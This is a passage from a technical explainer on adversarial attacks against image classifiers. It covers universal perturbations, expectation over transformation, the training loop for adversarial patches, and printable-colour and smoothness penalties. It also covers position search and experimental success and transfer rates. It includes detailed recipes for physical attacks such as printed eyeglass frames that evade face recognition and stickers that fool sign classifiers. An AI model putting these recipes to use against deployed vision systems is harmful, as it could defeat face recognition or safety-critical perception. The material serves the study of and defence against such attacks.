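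3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change r that gives xᵢ + v + r a different label from xᵢ.
4. Add r to v. If v now exceeds the norm budget, move it to the nearest point within the budget.
5. Keep going through the images until the fooling rate reaches the target.

Step 3 is the untargeted form of the 2013 problem, and DeepFool solves it approximately. The universal attack therefore runs a single-image attack repeatedly and accumulates the resulting perturbations.

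Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the perturbation v from 10,000 ImageNet images, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 10 levels out of 255. They added v to the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used. The fooling rate on six networks ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F, and was never more than two percentage points below the rate on the training images. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. The fooling rate counts every change of label, including changes on images that the network had already misclassified, so it isn't quite the same as an error rate.

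This algorithm has no way to aim at a chosen label. A simpler method does, and it is the one that carries over to patches. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) minimises

E[loss(x + δ, ŷ)],

where E stands for the average over images, by running projected gradient descent on a batch of sample images. This is the sum that Sharif and colleagues used, with unrelated photographs in place of many pictures of one face.

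An untargeted attack that maximises the average cross-entropy over many images can reach a high average while fooling few of them. As *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) explains, cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an optimiser can keep raising the average by making the network more and more wrong about a single image. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ on one image in a hundred, which is a loss of 99, and the loss on the other 99 images is zero. The average is 0.99, the same as if the perturbation had cut the probability of the correct label to 37% on all hundred. *Universal Adversarial Training* solves this by capping the loss for each image. A targeted attack is less exposed to the problem because it minimises the loss for the target label, which can't fall below zero, so an image that already has the target label can lower the average only a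 little further.

### Averaging over positions, sizes and angles

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found in preliminary experiments that universal perturbations, which are trained on many images, are not inherently more robust to transformations such as rotation and resizing than ordinary ones. Their remedy, expectation over transformation, includes such transformations in the optimisation. The usual targeted attack maximises log P(ŷ | x′), the log-probability of the target label ŷ for the altered image x′. They instead maximise the average of log P(ŷ | t(x′)) over transformations t, drawn at random from a distribution T that the attacker chooses. Each gradient step samples new transformations, applies them to x′ and computes the gradient back through them.

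They rescaled each flat image by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifted it, added noise and made it slightly lighter or darker. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target, and tested each attacked photograph under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label in 96.4% of cases and the correct one in 0.9%. Without an attack, it classified 70% of the transformed photographs correctly.

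A wider distribution of transformations requires a larger perturbation, and no perturbation can survive some distributions, such as one that replaces every pixel with a random value. Athalye and colleagues also kept a penalty on visible change, measured after the transformation in a colour space designed to match human perception. Apart from that measure, their method is the single-image attack with its objective averaged over the transformations.

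The attacker can compute this average over real photographs, simulated transformations or both. Eykholt and colleagues used both, arguing that simulation alone may miss subtle physical effects. They photographed their signs at various distances, angles and light levels, and added synthetic crops and brightness changes. Athalye and colleagues objected that every new attack would then need many photographs. Their own crude simulation was good enough for a 3D-printed turtle, which Inception v3 classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Simulation is the practical choice for a patch that should work in any scene, since the attacker cannot photograph unknown scenes in advance.

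Training has to include the variation the attack will face, whatever its source. Bauer reports that changes in lighting cut the success of the adversarial glasses by 50% when the training images did not include such changes, but had no such effect when they did. Sharif and colleagues allowed for only a little movement in the original glasses, shifting the frames by up to three pixels and rotating them by up to four degrees at each step.

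Neither averaging over images nor averaging over transformations requires a mask. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) trains a whole-image perturbation over both and keeps it within a norm budget. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) uses much the same gradient method for whole-image perturbations and patches, and averages over random affine transformations (shifts, rotations and changes of scale) for the patches.

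### The patch objective

Brown and colleagues combined all of this in one formula:

p̂ = arg max over p of E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))], with x ∼ X, t ∼ T, l ∼ L.

- p is the patch, an array of pixel values and the only thing the attacker adjusts. The best patch is p̂.
- x is an image drawn at random from the training set X.
- t is a random transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, drawn from T.
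- l is a random location, drawn from L.
- A is the patch application operator. It transforms p by t and pastes the result over x at l.
- Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the network gives to the target label ŷ, and E is the average over all the random draws.

The patch operator can be written with a mask as A(p, x, l, t) = (1 − m′)⊙x + m′⊙p′, where p′ and m′ are the patch and its mask after both have been transformed by t and moved to location l. The objective still contains the loss term from 2013, because the negative log-probability of the target label is the cross-entropy for that label.

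Taking the logarithm affects which patch scores best. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.99 on half of the images and 0.0001 on the rest, while another gives it 0.3 on all of them. The first patch has the higher average probability (0.495 versus 0.3), but the second has the higher average log-probability (−1.2 versus −4.6), so the second scores better on the objective. It may also have the higher success rate, because 0.3 is often enough to make "toaster" the top class when the remaining 0.7 is spread over 999 other classes. This isn't guaranteed, because the objective is only a stand-in for the success rate, used because it has a usable gradient.

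The table compares the ingredients of each attack.

| Attack | Region | Limit on the change | Images | Variation in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Whole image | L2 penalty | One | None |
| Sharif and colleagues | Eyeglass frames | Valid colours only | Photographs of one person | Small shifts and rotations |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Whole image | Norm budget | 10,000 | None |
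| Athalye and colleagues (flat images) | Whole image | Penalty on perceived change | One | Size, angle, position, light, noise |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stickers on a sign | Norm penalty | Photographs of one kind of sign | Distance, angle, light, cropping |
| Brown and colleagues | A patch anywhere | Valid colours only | Many unrelated photographs | Size, angle, position |

### The training loop and the path of the gradient

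The training program is public as *Code from Adversarial Patch*, a notebook by Brown, Mané and colleagues. It starts from a uniformly grey patch and repeats four steps 500 times:

1. Take a batch of photographs. For each one, draw a random scale, a rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way and a position at which the patch fits inside the image.
2. Apply the same transformation to the patch and to its circular mask, and compute image × (1 − mask) + patch × mask.
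3. Run the network on the pasted images and average the cross-entropy for the target label, "toaster".
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the patch, multiply it by a learning rate of 5 and subtract the result from the patch. The network's weights stay fixed.

The scale is the patch's diameter as a share of the image's width. It ranges from 0.1 to 1, so the patch covers between 0.8% and 79% of the image during training. According to a comment in the code, such a wide range worked well in practice. To train a patch that fools several networks, the program takes a step on each network in turn. Brown and colleagues trained some patches on five ImageNet networks together, and others on four to test transfer to the fifth.

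Step 4 requires passing the gradient back through the application operator. This is simple because, once the program has sampled the image, location and transformation, every pixel of the pasted image is a weighted sum of patch pixels plus a constant from the photograph. Backpropagation first gives the gradient for each pixel of the pasted image. Multiplying by the mask removes the gradients for pixels that belong to the photograph. The program then passes the remaining gradients back to the patch pixels, using the same weights as in the pasting.

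The weights come from bilinear interpolation. After a rotation or a change of size, the patch's pixels no longer line up with the image's, so the program colours each image pixel with a weighted average of the four nearest patch pixels. If an image pixel is half patch pixel 1 and half patch pixel 2, and its gradient is −0.8, each of those patch pixels receives −0.4. A patch pixel's total gradient is the sum of what it receives from every image pixel it helped to colour, across the whole batch. The location and the transformation need no gradient because the program draws them at random and doesn't optimise them.

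When the patch is pasted at a small scale, few of its pixels receive a gradient. At a scale of 0.1, the pasted copy has a hundredth as many pixels as the original patch, and each is computed from four of the original's pixels, so at most 4% of the original's pixels can receive a gradient from that placement. The rest can receive one only from other sampled placements.

The notebook clips the pasted image but not the underlying patch values, so pixels can get stuck in the way Carlini and Wagner warned about. This probably does less harm here than in an attack that looks for the smallest change, because the patch often needs fully dark or fully bright values anyway.

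### Disguises, smoothness and printable colours

An attacker may want the patch to resemble something harmless. Brown and colleagues propose adding the condition

‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε,

which keeps every value of the patch within ε of a chosen picture p_orig. This is a norm budget again, but it is centred on a picture of the attacker's choice and not on the image under attack. The attack may still change the scene as much as it likes where the patch goes. In their experiment they used a penalty on the L2 distance from a tie-dye pattern instead of the strict limit, along with a mask in the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patches kept much of their effect.

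Two other penalties, both from Sharif and colleagues, help a perturbation survive printing and photography. Total variation measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

For each pixel, the formula combines its differences from the next pixel down and the next pixel across, so a plain surface scores zero and a fine checkerboard scores high. Cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately, so a perturbation that relies on them may not work once printed. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, cites seven later studies that used the penalty. According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), another survey, a later attack on face recognition converges better because it applies the total-variation penalty only after a delay.

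The non-printability score deals with colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour space, photographed it, and reduced the colours they found to 30 representative ones. The score of a pixel is the product of its distances to all 30, and the score of a perturbation is the sum over its pixels. With just three printable greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0, while a pixel of 1.0 scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. Because the score is a product, a match with any one printable colour is enough to bring it to zero. The complete objective for the glasses was

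minimise Σ loss(x + r, ŷ) + 0.15·TV(r) + 0.25·NPS(r),

with the sum taken over the attacker's photographs.

Sharif and colleagues printed the frames for about 22 cents a pair, and three of them wore the glasses in front of a camera in a room without exterior windows. They avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of the pictures, though one wearer needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to fool one of the two networks. Impersonation was less reliable. Of six pairings of a wearer with a target, four succeeded in at least 87% of the pictures and the other two in about 16%.

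Athalye and colleagues treated printing errors as another random transformation. During training they multiplied each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifted it by up to 0.15. This method needs no measurements of the printer and suits printers like theirs, whose colours vary from one print to the next. However, it requires a larger perturbation, and they expected that a more exact model of the printer would have allowed a smaller one. Brown and colleagues did not optimise their patch for printing, and they suggest that this may have weakened it in one of their physical tests.

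### What each kind of freedom costs

The two averages can behave differently even for a four-pixel image. Suppose a linear scorer gives the image the score x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄, and an attacker wants to raise that score with a patch of two neighbouring pixels, (p₁, p₂), each between 0 and 1.

If the patch always covers the last two pixels, it contributes 3p₁ − p₂. The best patch is (1, 0), which adds 3 to the score. Now let the patch land on any of the three possible placements with equal probability:

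| Pixels covered | Contribution of the patch | With patch (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | p₁ − 2p₂ | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −2p₁ + 3p₂ | −2 |
| 3 and 4 | 3p₁ − p₂ | 3 |
| Average | (2/3)p₁ + 0·p₂ | 2/3 |

The gradient of the average is (2/3, 0), so the attacker does best by setting p₁ to 1, which adds 2/3 on average. The value of p₂ makes no difference because its three weights, −2, 3 and −1, sum to 0. An attacker who could fit a separate patch to each placement would add 1, 3 and 3, an average of 7/3. Most of the loss therefore comes from having to use the same patch everywhere.

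For a linear scorer, the photograph determines the score of the uncovered pixels and how much score the patch removes by covering the others, but neither depends on p. The gradient with respect to the patch is therefore the same for every image, and so is the best patch. Training on a thousand photographs gives the same patch as training on one. Making the patch work on any image does not weaken it, but making it work at any position removes more than three quarters of its effect.

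Deep networks differ in both respects. Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. Suppose a scorer slides the filter (3, −1) along the four pixels and outputs the highest of its three results. No image can score more than 3, and the patch (1, 0) produces that score at any position in any photograph. A pattern that strongly activates a filter in one place will do so in another, so requiring a patch to work anywhere weakens it much less than it does against the linear scorer.

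The same scorer shows why training no longer produces a universal patch automatically. Put a grey patch, (0.5, 0.5), on the first two pixels. If the rest of the image is black, the highest result is 1.5 and comes from pixels 2 and 3, so the gradient points towards a brighter p₂. If the last two pixels are (1, 0), they produce a 3, and the gradient for the patch is zero. A deep network has many such switches, and their settings depend on the photograph, so the gradient for the patch can point in different directions for different images. The optimiser has to find a pattern that works across all of them, so training needs a varied set of images. Convolution offers no comparable help with size and angle, because a filter that responds to a pattern at one scale or rotation may not respond to it at another.

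## What a small region changes in the mathematics

A whole-image attack with a norm budget searches a ball of images around the photograph, cut off where pixel values would leave the range from 0 to 1. A patch attack instead searches many flat boxes, one for each place where the patch could go.

### A ball and a union of boxes

For the earlier three-pixel image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), an L2 budget of 0.1 allows every image inside a sphere of radius 0.1 around that point. A one-pixel patch allows (p, 0.3, 0.5), (0.6, p, 0.5) or (0.6, 0.3, p), where p can be anything from 0 to 1. These are three line segments that cross at the original image, and the attacker has to pick one.

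The sphere is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so an optimiser can move from one allowed image towards another without exceeding the budget. The three lines together are not convex, because the point halfway between (1, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.6, 1, 0.5) is (0.8, 0.65, 0.5), which changes two pixels and so cannot be produced by a one-pixel patch.

The best line is not obvious from the gradient either. In the cat-and-dog classifier, the cat's lead is 4x₁ − 4x₂ − 2x₃, or 0.2 for this image. Turning pixel 1 black cuts the lead by 2.4, turning pixel 2 white cuts it by 2.8, and turning pixel 3 white cuts it by 1. Pixels 1 and 2 have equally large gradients, but pixel 2 can change more before it reaches the end of its range.

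A norm ball is also centred on the photograph, so each value can rise as far as it can fall, ignoring the limits of the pixel range. A patch's box allows any value from 0 to 1, whatever the photograph, so a value of 0.9 can fall by 0.9 but rise by only 0.1.

On a 224 by 224 colour image, a 20 by 20 patch has 205 × 205 = 42,025 possible positions. At each position, the attacker can set 1,200 of the image's 150,528 values.

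### Searching over positions

Within one box, projected gradient descent works as before, with pixel values clipped to the range from 0 to 1. But the box's position is a pair of whole numbers, so the loss has no gradient with respect to it. Brown and colleagues avoided choosing a position by averaging over random ones. An attacker who controls the placement can do better in principle, though running a full optimisation at all 42,025 positions would take a great deal of computation.

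In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) move the patch while optimising its colours. After each gradient step, they try shifting the patch a few pixels up, down, left and right, and keep the shift that raises the loss most, if any does. This takes four extra runs of the network per step, or one extra run if they try only one random direction. They keep the patch away from the centre of the image so that it doesn't hide the object.

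*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses no gradients. It tries either a nearby position for the patch or a new coloured square inside it, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The changes it tries become smaller as the search goes on.

A third method, from *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024), lets an optimiser adjust the position. It gives every possible position a continuous rating and places patches at the highest-rated positions. It then updates the ratings by gradient ascent, as if the selection were smooth. The gradient for a position's rating is a sum over all the pixels that a patch would cover there. Small changes in the ratings usually don't change the selection, so the program draws new random ratings when the attack is failing and the selection has not changed for three steps.

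The evidence is mixed on how much a good position helps an attack. Rao and colleagues report that finding vulnerable locations can strengthen an attack significantly. *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) reports that effective positions have similar distributions across networks, so an attacker can learn on a surrogate where to try first. But *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) found only a slight and statistically insignificant gain from putting patches where the network was most sensitive to the pixels. It mattered more whether a patch was in the type of location it had been trained for.

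These results are compatible. Rao and colleagues fit the colours and the position together for a single image, whereas the patches in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* came from expectation over transformation. In addition, sensitivity describes the effect of a small change to the original pixels, but a patch changes them by a large amount.

### A distance for each image, or a success rate for an area

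For each image, the 2013 method returns the size of the smallest successful perturbation it found. These sizes give the success rate at any norm budget. A patch attack fixes the area in advance and returns a single success rate for that area. Results such as "an average distortion of 0.0065" and "90% success at 5% of the image" therefore can't be compared directly, because the first is a perturbation size and the second is a success rate at a given area.

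An attacker could instead look for the smallest successful patch on each image. This search has a clear answer for a patch made for one image, because a larger patch can always do at least as well as a smaller one inside it by copying the image into its extra pixels. A universal patch can't do this because it covers something different on every photograph. Its success rate therefore need not rise steadily with its area, and researchers have to measure it at each size.

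Like the 2013 distances, a patch's success rate can understate the attacker, because a better optimiser might raise it.

### How far each change moves a linear score

A linear score gives a first estimate of how much the patch's small area limits the attack. Suppose the weights of the 150,528 values have an average magnitude of m. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that helps the attack shifts the score by 150,528 × 8/255 × m, or about 4,722m, according to the εmn formula of Goodfellow and colleagues.

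A patch covering 2% of the values contains 3,011 of them, roughly a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker sets each value in the patch to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 if its weight is negative. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each one moves by 0.5 on average, and the score shifts by 3,011 × 0.5 × m, or about 1,505m. The faint change shifts the score about three times as much.

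| Change | Values changed | Average shift in score | L2 size | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 everywhere | 150,528 | 4,722m | 12.2 | 0.03 |
| Patch on 2% of the values | 3,011 | 1,505m | 31.7 | about 1 |
| Patch on 6.3% of the values | 9,445 | 4,722m | 56.1 | about 1 |

The two attacks are equal when half the patch's share of the image is 8/255, so the patch covers 16/255, or 6.3%, of the image. That is a square of about 56 by 56 pixels. This share does not depend on m or the size of the image.

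The 2% patch looks very inefficient by L2 size, since it is 2.6 times as large as the faint change and has a third of the effect. An attacker with a limit on L2 size should therefore spread the change out, but one with a limit on area has no reason to care about L2.

The estimate assumes that the score is linear, that the weights under the patch are typical of the whole image, and that they are unrelated to the original pixel values. If positive and negative weights are equally common, the average move is 0.5 even when pixel values are not evenly spread, because a pixel's room to rise and its room to fall always add up to 1. The L2 size does depend on the spread. It would be 27 for a uniformly grey background and 39 for one made only of black and white values. The figure for the faint change ignores the limits of the pixel range, which would lower it by less than 2%.

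In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of estimate on real networks. For each image, they picked a random subset of the values and let projected gradient descent change only those. A linear model predicts that, under an L∞ budget, success depends only on the budget multiplied by the share of values the attack may change. Under an L2 budget, the multiplier is the square root of that share. On ResNet-50 with 10,000 ImageNet images, the curves for different shares nearly coincided after this rescaling. Smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

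The linear estimate also roughly predicts how large a patch must be. In Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attacks on Inception v3, the largest change to any value averaged only 0.004. A patch that changes its values by 0.5 on average would need to cover 0.8% of the image to have the same effect, which is the area of a 20 by 20 patch on a 224 by 224 image. When Croce and colleagues ran Rao and colleagues' white-box attack with patches of that size, it succeeded on 98.3% of images for a VGG network and 82.2% for a ResNet. The assumptions do not justify agreement this close, since the networks differ and the attack also optimised the patch's position.

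The assumption of typical weights is less safe when the attacker can choose the patch's location. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest 2% average about 3.3m. An attacker who could change exactly the image values with those weights would shift the score by about 5,000m, more than the faint change to the whole image does. But a patch covers neighbouring values, whatever their weights. If the large weights are scattered at random, every block of 3,000 values contains nearly the same mix, and the best position beats an average one by only a few per cent. Position matters more when large weights cluster, for instance on the object that the network is classifying.

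The size of the change to each pixel is the more serious problem. A change of 8/255 stays fairly close to the original image, where the gradient is still a reasonable guide. A patch changes values by 0.5 on average, which is far enough for the gradient to change too. New features may respond strongly to the patch, or features that were sensitive at first may stop responding. The real effect can be larger or smaller than the gradient's estimate, depending partly on how the network combines evidence from different parts of the image. Godfrey and colleagues' experiments do not settle this for patches, because random values are spread over the whole picture while a patch is concentrated in one place.

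### Whether concentrating the change helps

The most effective way to shift a linear score under an L∞ budget is to change every value by the same amount, and under an L2 budget it is to change each value in proportion to its weight. Under an L1 budget, it is to change the most heavily weighted values first, each as far as its range allows. Concentrating the change should therefore help most under L1, and only if some weights are much larger than others.

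Shirian and colleagues tested how far L1 attacks depend on large changes to individual values. When they capped the change to any one value, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success against ordinary networks by making smaller changes to more values. The median "effective support", the number of equal changes that would give the same L1 and L2 norms, nearly tripled.

They also checked whether the capped attacks were simply making a smaller total change. For each image where a capped attack had succeeded, they reran the uncapped attack with exactly the same total change. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, the largest change was typically 0.46 without the cap and 0.016 with it, and the effective support was 215 values without the cap and 1,770 with it. The uncapped attack succeeded on 97% of these images, so the same total change usually worked whether it was concentrated in a few values or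 spread over many.

However, the 97% figure compares particular programs, some of which search poorly without a cap. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, one attack's success rate rose from 63.5% to 78.75% when Shirian and colleagues added a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed solutions available to it. The threshold also matters, since the tightest cap that preserved 95% of an attack's success had a median of 8/255, but preserving 99% required 32/255.

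Results varied more among networks trained on adversarial examples. One network trained against L1 attacks behaved much like the ordinary ones, and a cap of 32/255 preserved over 95% of one attack's success. On two transformers trained against L∞ attacks, every cap tested reduced the same attack's success to below 95% of its uncapped rate, while a different attack stayed above that threshold with a cap of 64/255 on one transformer and 4/255 on the other. Some of these comparisons depend on tiny differences. The attack on the L1-trained network succeeded on only 8.65% of images without a cap, so a loss of half a percentage point would have put it below the threshold.

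Duhme and colleagues compared perturbations under p-norms from p = 1 to p = 2, using nine networks and four image collections. To make the attacks equally effective, they chose each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They measured sparsity, or how far a few large changes dominate, and smoothness, for example by how little the perturbation changes when blurred. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between the two.

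Sparsity peaked at around p = 1.3, rather than at p = 1 as one might expect. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to their use of a different algorithm at p = 1, so it may have little to do with the norm itself. On adversarially trained networks, attacks with p close to 1 had to change almost all the pixels, which suggests that such training is especially effective against sparse changes.

Both studies examine how an optimiser divides up a total, and neither requires the changed pixels to be neighbours. A patch on 2% of the image would have an effective support of about 2,260 values whether its pixels formed a block or were scattered. Smoothness comes closer to the idea of a region, but a patch with a busy pattern is sparse but not smooth. The 2% patch also has an L1 size of about 1,505, some 75 times the main L1 budget for ImageNet in Shirian and colleagues' study. That budget was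 20, enough to turn six black pixels white.

### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Sparse attacks that can change pixels anywhere in the image are a closer comparison. The extreme case is the one-pixel attack, which is also the smallest possible patch. With more pixels, a sparse attack has far more possible locations than a patch. An attacker can choose 50 pixels from a 224 by 224 image in about 10¹⁷⁰ ways, but can place a 20 by 20 patch in only 42,025 positions.

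Attacks are much more effective when they can scatter the pixels they change. Croce and colleagues changed 50 scattered pixels, 0.1% of the image, and raised the error rate to 98.2% on VGG and 95.8% on ResNet. Their search with 20 by 20 patches, which change eight times as many pixels, had success rates of 87.8% and 79.5% with the same limit of 10,000 queries. The error rates include images that the networks already got wrong, so they are not exactly comparable with the success rates, but the networks classified very few images correctly after the scattered attack.

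In the same experiments, Croce and colleagues also tested white-box gradient attacks on scattered pixels. Under the same pixel limit, the best of these reached error rates of only 87.0% and 81.2%, lower than those of their own search, which uses no gradients. With patches, the white-box attack did better than the search. This makes sense if the difficulty lies in the discrete choice of which pixels to change, since a patch has far fewer possible positions than there are possible sets of 50 pixels.

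Zhong and Liu combined gradient attacks with random search to compare scattered pixels with blocks of similar pixel count. The table gives the accuracy under attack. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class version of ImageNet.

| Images | Network | Scattered pixels | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (20 pixels, or one 5 by 5 patch) | Ordinary | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained on scattered changes | 61.7% | 26.7% |
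| ImageNet-100 (200 pixels, or two 10 by 10 patches) | Ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | Trained on scattered changes | 61.2% | 10.0% |

Scattered pixel changes and patches both defeat ordinary networks, with scattered changes slightly more effective. Training on scattered changes protects a network much less against patches than against scattered changes, even though the number of changed pixels is nearly the same. An L0 budget therefore describes a patch attack poorly, because it treats the two kinds of change as the same threat.

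Zhong and Liu also limited how much each pixel value could change inside a region of fixed shape. They tested a circle of 208 pixels and a large letter "A" of 1,747 pixels on an ordinary ImageNet-100 network that classified 83.0% of unaltered images correctly.

| Largest change per value | Accuracy with circle | Accuracy with letter "A" |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 16/255 | 24.0% | 0.8% |
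| 32/255 | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| 64/255 | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The linear rule fits these results fairly well. The circle at 64/255 and the letter at 8/255 have almost the same product of pixel count and permitted change per pixel, and they reduced accuracy to 8.8% and 2.0% respectively. The letter, which is larger and fainter, reduced accuracy somewhat more than the rule predicts.

A tight cap on changes to individual values weakened the attack confined to the small circle. In the L1 experiments, a capped attack could compensate by changing other pixels more, but an attack confined to 208 pixels has no others to change. An attacker who can reach the whole image may not need large changes to individual values, but a small patch uses them to compensate for its size.

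## Patch experiments on image classifiers

### How much of the image a patch must cover

Brown and colleagues measured how often a patch made a network answer "toaster" at different patch sizes. For each size, they pasted it at random positions on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet test images. They compared four patches:

- one trained on five networks together (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19), with its success rate averaged over all five
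- one trained and tested on a single network
- one trained on four of the networks and tested on the fifth
- a plain photograph of a toaster

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) reports its success rates as curves, without percentages. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) puts the success rate at about 90% for a patch covering about 10% of the image, given white-box access. A disguised patch had to cover about 35% for a similar rate. A disc that covers 10% of a square image is 36% as wide as the image, so even the undisguised patch is prominent. With 400 images, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

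The photograph of a toaster, used as a control, did much worse than the trained patches. The patches look a little like toasters themselves, but if that resemblance were enough to explain their success, the photograph should have done at least as well.

Brown and colleagues contrast the patch that had to fool an unseen network with an attack that changes one pixel of a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, or 0.1% of its area. The patch needed more area, but the one-pixel attack has an easier task. According to Karmon and colleagues, the one-pixel attack makes the classifier mislabel about 70% of images but produces a class chosen by the attacker on only 20% to 30%. It also picks a new pixel for every image, whereas the toaster patch has to work on photographs the attacker has never seen.

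### One image or many

Karmon and colleagues wanted to know how small a patch could be if it didn't have to work after printing, rotation or resizing. They attacked Inception v3 with a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, which covers 2% of a 299 by 299 image. They placed it near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the main object.

Their loss works on logits and has two parts. With x′ as the patched image and z as a class's logit, the attack solves

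maximise z_target(x′) − z_top(x′),

where "top" is the class that currently has the highest logit. Each step therefore raises the target and lowers its strongest competitor. Their main formula subtracts the logit of the image's original class throughout, while their step-by-step algorithm subtracts whichever class is in the lead.

Suppose the logits start at 9 for "lifeboat", 8 for "canoe" and 2 for the target, "terrier". After some steps they might be 0, 8 and 7. Under the main formula, "terrier" now leads "lifeboat" by 7, although the network outputs "canoe". The algorithm would have switched to lowering "canoe" as soon as "canoe" took the lead. Taken literally, the algorithm's two terms cancel once the target leads, so "top" must mean the highest class other than the target. Carlini and Wagner's loss has almost the same form, but it stops at a chosen margin, while this attack continues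 until the target has a probability of at least 90%.

In the first experiment, each patch had to work on only one image, at one position and for one target class. Its pixel values could also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which is impossible in a printed or displayed picture. The network gave the target class at least 90% probability in 79% of cases, ranked it first in 91%, and misclassified the image in 98%. The paper is inconsistent about the number of trials. It describes 100 combinations of image, target and position, but reports the 79% as a share of 110 and later mentions success on "75 out of 100". These differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

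These patches were extremely fragile. Shifting one by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence. A patch also failed when moved to another photograph, unless a border of the original photograph, about 25% of pixels wide on each side, moved with it. The optimiser had evidently fitted the patch to the exact pixels around it.

In the second experiment, at every training step, Karmon and colleagues picked a random image from a set of 100 and a random position for the patch. They trained 28 patches this way, one with valid pixel values and one with unrestricted values for each of 14 targets. They then pasted every patch into the bottom-right corner of 100 new images.

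| Result on unseen images | Valid pixels | Unrestricted values |
|---|---|---|
| Target has at least 90% probability | 28.3% | 43% |
| Target is the top class | 74.1% | 89% |
| Network no longer gives the original class | 78.9% | 100% |

A patch covering 2% of the image can be universal, at least on the network it was trained on. Requiring valid pixels lowers targeted success by about 15 percentage points.

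The patches seem to have been less effective in the corner than elsewhere. When Karmon and colleagues moved the unrestricted patches across whole images, two pixels at a time, the target class reached 90% probability at 83% of positions, compared with 43% of images in the corner test. Many of the other positions cover part of the object, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Easy and hard targets

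The average of 74.1% combines targets with very different results. Karmon and colleagues used patches with valid pixels and recorded each target's average score on images from each of 40 original classes. Averaged over all the classes, "baseball" scored 0.93 and "volcano" 0.11. The baseball patch scored at least 0.92 on 36 of the classes, while the volcano patch never scored above 0.49.

A class with a distinctive local texture, such as a baseball's, may be easier to fit into a small square than one that depends on the shape of a whole scene, but this is a guess based on only 14 targets. The limit on pixel values also matters. Without it, a patch targeting the class "volcano" worked at almost every position on a photograph of a gondola.

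The original class also seems to matter. On images of a hatchet, the baseball patch scored 0.50 and no other patch scored above 0.07. But the 100 test images are spread over 40 classes, with only two or three per class, so a single photograph on which most patches fail could produce a row like this.

The success rate for one target class can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for another. "Toaster", the target in Brown and colleagues' experiments, may be easier or harder to target than the average ImageNet class.

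### Networks the patch has not seen

The patch that Brown and colleagues trained on four networks also fooled the fifth, though it had to be larger than the white-box patches to do so. It worked much better than the toaster photograph. All five were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and two of them, VGG16 and VGG19, have very similar architectures.

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) tested transfer on a much larger scale in *ImageNet-Patch*. They wanted a quick benchmark that people could run without training a patch, so they made ten patches for ten targets, including "plate", "banana" and "electric guitar". Each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels, which is 5% of a 224 by 224 image. They trained each patch on three networks together, making 5,000 passes through 20 photographs with random rotations and shifts. They then pasted all ten onto 5,000 other photographs and ran 127 networks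 on the results.

| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used in training) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 (used in training) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet (used in training) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50, three adversarially trained versions | 53.5% to 64.1% | 38.5% to 49.5% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

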